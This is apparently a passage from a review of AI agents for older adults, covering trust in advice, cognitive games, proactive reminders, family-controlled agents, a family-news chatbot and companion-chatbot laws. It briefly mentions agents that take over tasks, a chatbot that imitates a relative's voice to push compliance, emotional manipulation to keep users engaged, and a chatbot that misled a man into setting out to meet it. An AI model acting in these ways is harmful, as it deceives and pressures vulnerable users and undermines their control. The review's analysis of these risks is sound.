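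In Liu's experiments, GPT-5 had the correct solution to every problem, so they could not show whether people notice mistakes. For health and money, noticing mistakes is the ability that matters most. Older people might be worse at it because fewer of them have used a chatbot long enough to see it go wrong. Or they might be better at it, since someone who has paid a mortgage for 25 years may spot bad mortgage advice that a student would accept. The comparison of younger and older adults' trust in AI doesn't settle this, because a questionnaire about trust doesn't show what people do when the advice is wrong.

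A fair test must count how often people accept good advice as well as bad. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions, 80 correctly and 20 wrongly. One user accepts 76 of the correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones. Another accepts 40 of the correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones. The first user can often tell good advice from bad, while the second accepts half of each, which is no better than chance. If researchers counted only the wrong answers accepted, the two would look equally good at judging.

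### Agents that give the user something to do

An agent can also exercise the mind by asking questions instead of answering them. In *An Avatar-Guided Integrated Platform for Social and Cognitive Engagement in Older Adults*, Ouyang and Yow (2026) combined a language-model companion with thinking games. Their avatar, AMI, chats with users and guides them through tasks such as sorting objects into categories, thinking of uses for things, and naming as many words of a certain kind as they can. A language model checks the words, so users can answer freely.

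Twelve nursing home residents in China, with an average age of 81, tried AMI for 30 minutes. They found it easy to use and wanted to use it again. Ouyang and Yow did not measure whether it improved the residents' thinking, and such a short session was very unlikely to. The ACTIVE trial suggests that people who played AMI's games regularly would get better at the games but at little else. The app in Spain and Sweden also included thinking games, and its users did no better on the thinking test after 18 months.

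An agent might do more good by letting users do part of a task they already care about. For instance, it could ask a man which of his bills looks wrong before telling him. This is similar to the guided version of GPT-4 that reduced the harm to students in Bastani's study, and to the mix of support and challenge that Lindenberger and colleagues recommended for older people.

Many users may not want an agent that gives hints instead of answers. In Liu's second experiment, 61% of the people with AI used it mainly to get answers, and 27% used it for hints or explanations. Of the 15 Australians with Alexa, 12 chose help with activities and appointments as a goal, and only four chose "active minds", which offered mental stimulation through audiobooks, podcasts, news and short videos. A trial of an agent that gives hints should therefore also record how many people abandon it for one that gives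 the answer.

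## Keeping the user in control: design studies and legal rules

Designers of an agent decide how much of a task to leave to the user and who starts the conversation. A reactive agent, which waits for the user to speak first, doesn't interrupt people, but it helps only those who remember to ask. A man who has forgotten his tablets won't ask whether he has taken them, and a lonely woman may find it hardest to start a conversation when she most needs one. A proactive agent, which can speak first, could help them both but would sometimes interrupt them when they were busy or asleep.

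The people around retirement age who discussed the virtual coach mostly wanted it to wait until they asked. Tsiourti, Joly and colleagues (2014), in *Virtual Assistive Companions for Older Adults*, found more interest in an agent that speaks first. They held focus groups and interviews with older people, professional caregivers and psychologists about a companion that would supplement human care. According to An and colleagues, the 20 older people interviewed lived in the Netherlands and Switzerland and tended to forget things. They wanted an agent to keep an up-to-date plan of their day, check whether they had followed it and decide when to remind them. Some welcomed prompts, for example to exercise, but wanted to be able to switch them off completely.

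An off switch may make interruptions acceptable, but it is risky for forgetful people. Someone annoyed by a reminder during a film might switch off all reminders and forget having done so. Designers could make it easy to pause reminders until the next morning and require confirmation to turn them off for good.

Much of the conflict disappears if the user decides in advance what the agent may bring up. If a woman asks her speaker to remind her about her tablets at eight each morning, it speaks first every day, but on her instructions. It is harder to justify an agent that interrupts her because its software infers that she is sad or has been sitting too long. One companion in An and colleagues' review started conversations when it detected that the user was walking.

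Older people also wanted control over what an agent tells others. In one study in the same review, participants wanted to approve any health information before it reached their doctor. One wanted the agent to "tell whoever that I'm a happy person", but a doctor trying to detect depression would also need to hear about signs of low mood.

### When the family also wants a say

When relatives help to run an older person's agent, they may also give it instructions. Singh and Martin-Hammond (2026), in *Exploring Expectations, Ethical Dimensions, and Values for Voice-Enabled AI Assistants*, studied this situation through speculative design, in which participants invent a future technology and then criticise it. The participants were three people aged 75 to 85 who received care from relatives, and six family caregivers, four of whom were older adults themselves. The two groups met separately for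 four workshops each between January and April 2024. The agents they designed existed only as sketches and scenarios.

The older participants liked the idea of reminders to do things like stretching, but they wanted to decide how involved the agent would be and to override it if it became too intrusive. One wanted a "kill switch".

The caregivers wanted a more active agent, one that might list the equipment a patient would need at home or suggest why someone was awake all night. They also hoped it could persuade older people to accept help. One imagined the actor Harrison Ford telling people that it was fine to wear adult diapers. Another caregiver, who was also an older adult, doubted that this would be necessary because people grow thick-skinned with age. The group generally agreed that it could help in some situations for the agent to imitate a familiar voice, such as by reading scripture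 at bedtime in the caregiver's voice.

A conversational agent that speaks in a daughter's voice may comfort her father when it reads him a psalm. But it puts pressure on him when it tells him to take a pill he has refused, and he may not realise that a machine is speaking. An off switch offers little protection if using it feels like silencing his daughter. The two groups in the study never met to negotiate, so the study can't show how families would settle such disagreements.

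The caregivers also saw risks in an agent that did too much. One said the user should be interacting with it "instead of it taking over", which could easily happen, and gave the example of an agent that insists on a gallon of water a day for someone who barely drinks eight ounces. The same caregiver suggested that the agent respond only to registered voices, to protect health information. But whoever manages the list could then exclude a friend, or even the older person.

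Cost can limit control too. One older participant started a quiz on an Echo and was surprised to learn that it would cost $7.95 a month after a free trial. Participants pointed out that someone who relied on such a device for care might have to keep paying or lose that support.

Singh and Martin-Hammond recommend that users be able to override or disable an agent's suggestions easily, and that the agent recognise when someone needs a human. Only three people took part as care recipients, so these recommendations still need testing and do not show what most older people want.

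### Matching help to the stage of ageing

An and colleagues suggest changing an agent's role as its user ages. They combine three stages of ageing, proposed by Caldeira and colleagues, with a classification of the roles AI can play in a shared task:

| Stage | The person's situation | What the agent would do |
|---|---|---|
| Active coping | Manages daily life with little help | Assist with particular tasks while the user stays in charge |
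| Adaptive coping | Has a specific difficulty, such as a risk of falling | Take over some tasks, such as watching for an emergency and contacting a caregiver |
| Passive coping | Has lost much of their independence and needs extensive care | Handle whole parts of tasks, alongside other care |

Some older people want something similar. *Navigating Privacy and Trust* (Larubbio, Grba and Freed, 2025) describes a study in which Chang and colleagues showed older people storyboards about an agent that shared information with their caregivers. Participants thought that who the agent worked for should change over time. They wanted it to preserve the older person's control for as long as possible and share more with others if that person's health declined.

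The proposal is untested, and its stages are broad. A woman who is losing her sight may need an agent to read her letters aloud but still be able to manage her investments well on her own. If the agent assigns her a single stage for all tasks, it will help too little with the letters or too much with the investments. Setting the level of help separately for each task would suit her better.

People can also recover, as did some care recipients in Singh and Martin-Hammond's study who had needed help only for a while after a serious medical procedure. The classification of AI roles includes a "reciprocal" one, in which the person and the AI can pass tasks back and forth. An and colleagues do not assign this role to any stage, although it would suit someone recovering from a hip operation.

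The biggest difficulty is deciding who should judge which stage the user is at. An and colleagues suggest that the agent could infer this from its interactions with the user, taking account of physical abilities, thinking, emotions and social roles. They acknowledge that this would require collecting a lot of personal data, when privacy is already older people's most common concern.

An agent's mistakes could also reduce people's control. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 users have begun to need more help. The agent correctly identifies 40 of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the other 950 (95 people). It would then increase its help for 135 people, about 70% of whom did not need it.

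Such a mistake could produce evidence that seems to confirm it. For example, a woman might ask for the date several times a day because she enjoys hearing a voice. If the agent takes this as a sign of failing memory, it might start managing her appointments. She would no longer need to keep track of them, so she might get out of practice and ask more questions, which the agent would count as further decline.

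To reduce this risk, the agent could propose a change and let the user refuse it. It could also hand the task back for a week every few months, to see how well she manages alone. This would give her a way to regain control.

Asking for consent will not always be enough, because some people with dementia do not recognise that they need help. A user who is still well could name the people who may later approve more help for her and list the decisions they must leave to her. Those people could still misjudge her condition, but at least she would have chosen them.

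### An agent that passes on family news

Control over an agent also includes being able to use it without losing touch with other people. In *Dialogue Agents that Share Family Information to Strengthen Grandparent–Grandchild Relationships*, Mitsuno, Ban and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot meant to bring relatives closer. It talked separately to a grandparent and a grandchild on LINE, Japan's most popular messaging app, and told each what the other had been doing. For instance, when a grandmother wrote that she was at home cleaning the shoe rack, the chatbot mentioned that her grandchild had also spent time at home the other day.

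The chatbot estimated when each person woke up and went to bed, and sent about five questions a day on topics such as sleep, lunch and plans for tomorrow. If someone did not answer within six hours, it sent a reminder. Mitsuno and colleagues designed each exchange to last about a minute, to make it less tiring. After its third message, the chatbot replied only with stock phrases or stickers, so nobody could have a long conversation with it. Such a limit might also reduce the risk of emotional dependence.

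The experiment lasted ten days and included 52 pairs, with average ages of 77 and 22. In half the pairs, the chatbot passed on news an average of about 12 times per person. In the other half, it talked to both people but shared nothing. The chatbot combined rules with a language model, so the results are more relevant to current agents than those of most older studies.

In answer to an open question about how the relationship had changed, 14 of the 26 grandparents who received news described a positive change, compared with 4 of the 26 who did not receive it. Among grandchildren, the figures were 16 and 6. Coders classified the answers without knowing which group each came from. One grandparent wrote that the news "made me want to see them".

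However, a standard rating of closeness showed no effect. Mitsuno and colleagues could use these ratings from only 29 grandparents, because the other 23 had failed an attention check. With so few ratings, the study may have missed a real improvement. But participants knew when they were in a group whose messages might be shared, which may have encouraged them to say that sharing had brought them closer.

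The evidence was also mixed on whether sharing news made grandparents keener to use the chatbot. Those who received news needed fewer reminders to reply (a median of zero, compared with one), but they did not reply significantly faster or express a significantly stronger intention to use it. Anxiety fell in both groups, so sharing news does not explain the fall. Everyone had a chatbot, so the experiment cannot show whether using one reduced anxiety.

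Mitsuno and colleagues did not report whether relatives called or visited each other more often. A grandmother who hears that her grandson is in Tokyo might ring to ask about his trip, or she might not ring because she already knows how he is. The result on felt closeness therefore does not show whether the agent would increase human contact or replace some of it.

Sharing news also creates a new problem of control. The chatbot asked people where they were and when they had gone to bed, and families could use the answers to check up on an older relative. Participants had agreed in advance that parts of their conversations might be shared. Mitsuno and colleagues acknowledge that people would need more detailed control over what the chatbot passes on if it discussed more private subjects.

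### Laws on companion chatbots

California, New York and China all have rules in force for AI companions. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) contains the text of California's law, SB 243. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California State Legislature adopted Bill amending the California Business and Professions Code*. The New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) sets out when companies must tell New Yorkers that a companion is not human. The law firm Manatt's summary, *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, describes the penalties.

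| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 |
| Notice that the companion is not human | If a reasonable person could be misled, and for all users known to be minors | For all users, at the start of use, but no more than once a day |
| Notice at least every three hours of continuous use | Only for known minors, with a reminder to take a break | For all users, but with no need to suggest a break |
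| Procedure for responding to suicidal users | Required | Required |
| Special rules for older users | None | None |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

From July 2027, California companies must also report each year how often they have referred users to crisis services.

Earlier versions of California's law would have done more for older people. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the July 2025 version, *SB 243* (2025), chatbots would have had to tell adults as well as minors every three hours that they were artificial. Companies would also have had to take reasonable steps to avoid emotionally manipulating users to keep them engaged. The final law dropped the requirement on manipulation and limited the three-hour disclosure to minors.

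Neither state's law covers every agent an older person might depend on. California exempts stand-alone smart speakers that neither sustain a relationship with the user nor tend to provoke an emotional response. New York exempts systems used mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. A basic speaker that reminds someone to take tablets is therefore probably exempt in both states. The laws concern emotional attachment and suicide much more than memory or judgement.

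The two laws also leave out what many older people in the design studies asked for. Neither limits how often a companion may start a conversation or requires a way to switch off its suggestions while keeping the rest of the service.

China's rules go further for older users. Five government bodies issued them on 10 April 2026, to take effect on 15 July, according to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa. They apply to AI services for the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) reports that the measures require steps against addiction and extra protection for minors and elderly users.

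A draft published in December 2025 proposed alerting users after two consecutive hours of use and giving them an easy way to leave, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026). These details describe the draft, not necessarily the law now in force.

Age is a crude guide to who needs protection. A healthy 70-year-old may resent extra safeguards that a 55-year-old with early dementia needs. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise the Chinese measures for using a single criterion to identify vulnerable groups, and propose considering people's mental condition as well. This might direct protection to the right people, but companies would need to collect sensitive information or guess at it from conversations. The proposal to match agents to stages of ageing has the same problem.

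### Whether reminders reduce dependence

New York's notices are supposed to "interrupt extended use", according to the governor's announcement, reposted by Flack Broadcasting as *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*. But the notices only have to tell users that they are not talking to a human. This might help someone who has been deceived, like the man who set out to meet a Meta chatbot. California's "reasonable person" test might not have protected him, because a chatbot that would not mislead a reasonable person can still mislead someone with cognitive impairment.

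People can become emotionally dependent on a conversational agent without mistaking it for a person. Julie, with her AI companion, and Jack, with his smart speaker, both knew that they were talking to a machine. Reminding them would give them no new information and no other source of company.

Under New York's three-hour rule, the number of notices required also depends on how people divide up their time. Someone who talks to a companion for 20 minutes nine times a day spends three hours with it, but the law may require only one notice that day. In the Guangzhou survey, loneliness was linked to how dependent people felt on the agent but not clearly to how often they used it, which is another reason to doubt that limiting use is enough.

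Research on older people offers little direct support for these notices. The trial of talking robots in Tokyo and the larger ChatGPT trial did not test them. California's law requires companies to use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts, but its text gives no evidence for a break every three hours. In an analysis of a later bill to extend the law, the California Senate Judiciary Committee notes that many studies describe companion chatbots as addictive and call for more research into their effects.

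Some of the evidence behind the public debate comes from much younger people. Huanqiu's *AI拟人化互动迎来新规范*, a Chinese news report on the measures, cites a survey of 2,903 internet users aged 18 to 40. When they had thoughts that were hard to share, 56% chose to confide in AI and 14% in a person. An 80-year-old widow may have different reasons for confiding in a chatbot, and fewer people to confide in.

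Any effect might also fade, as the effect of reminders may have in Scullin's smartphone trial and the small Japanese smartwatch pilot. Both studies used prompts to do something useful, so they are only indirect evidence about notices that interrupt a conversation people are enjoying.

A trial could randomly assign older users of companion agents to receive no notice, a notice that the companion is a machine, or a suggestion to ring a friend they had named beforehand. Researchers could compare how often people rang or met others, and how they coped when the companion was unavailable. The suggestion to ring a friend seems most likely to increase human contact, but some users might find it bossy.
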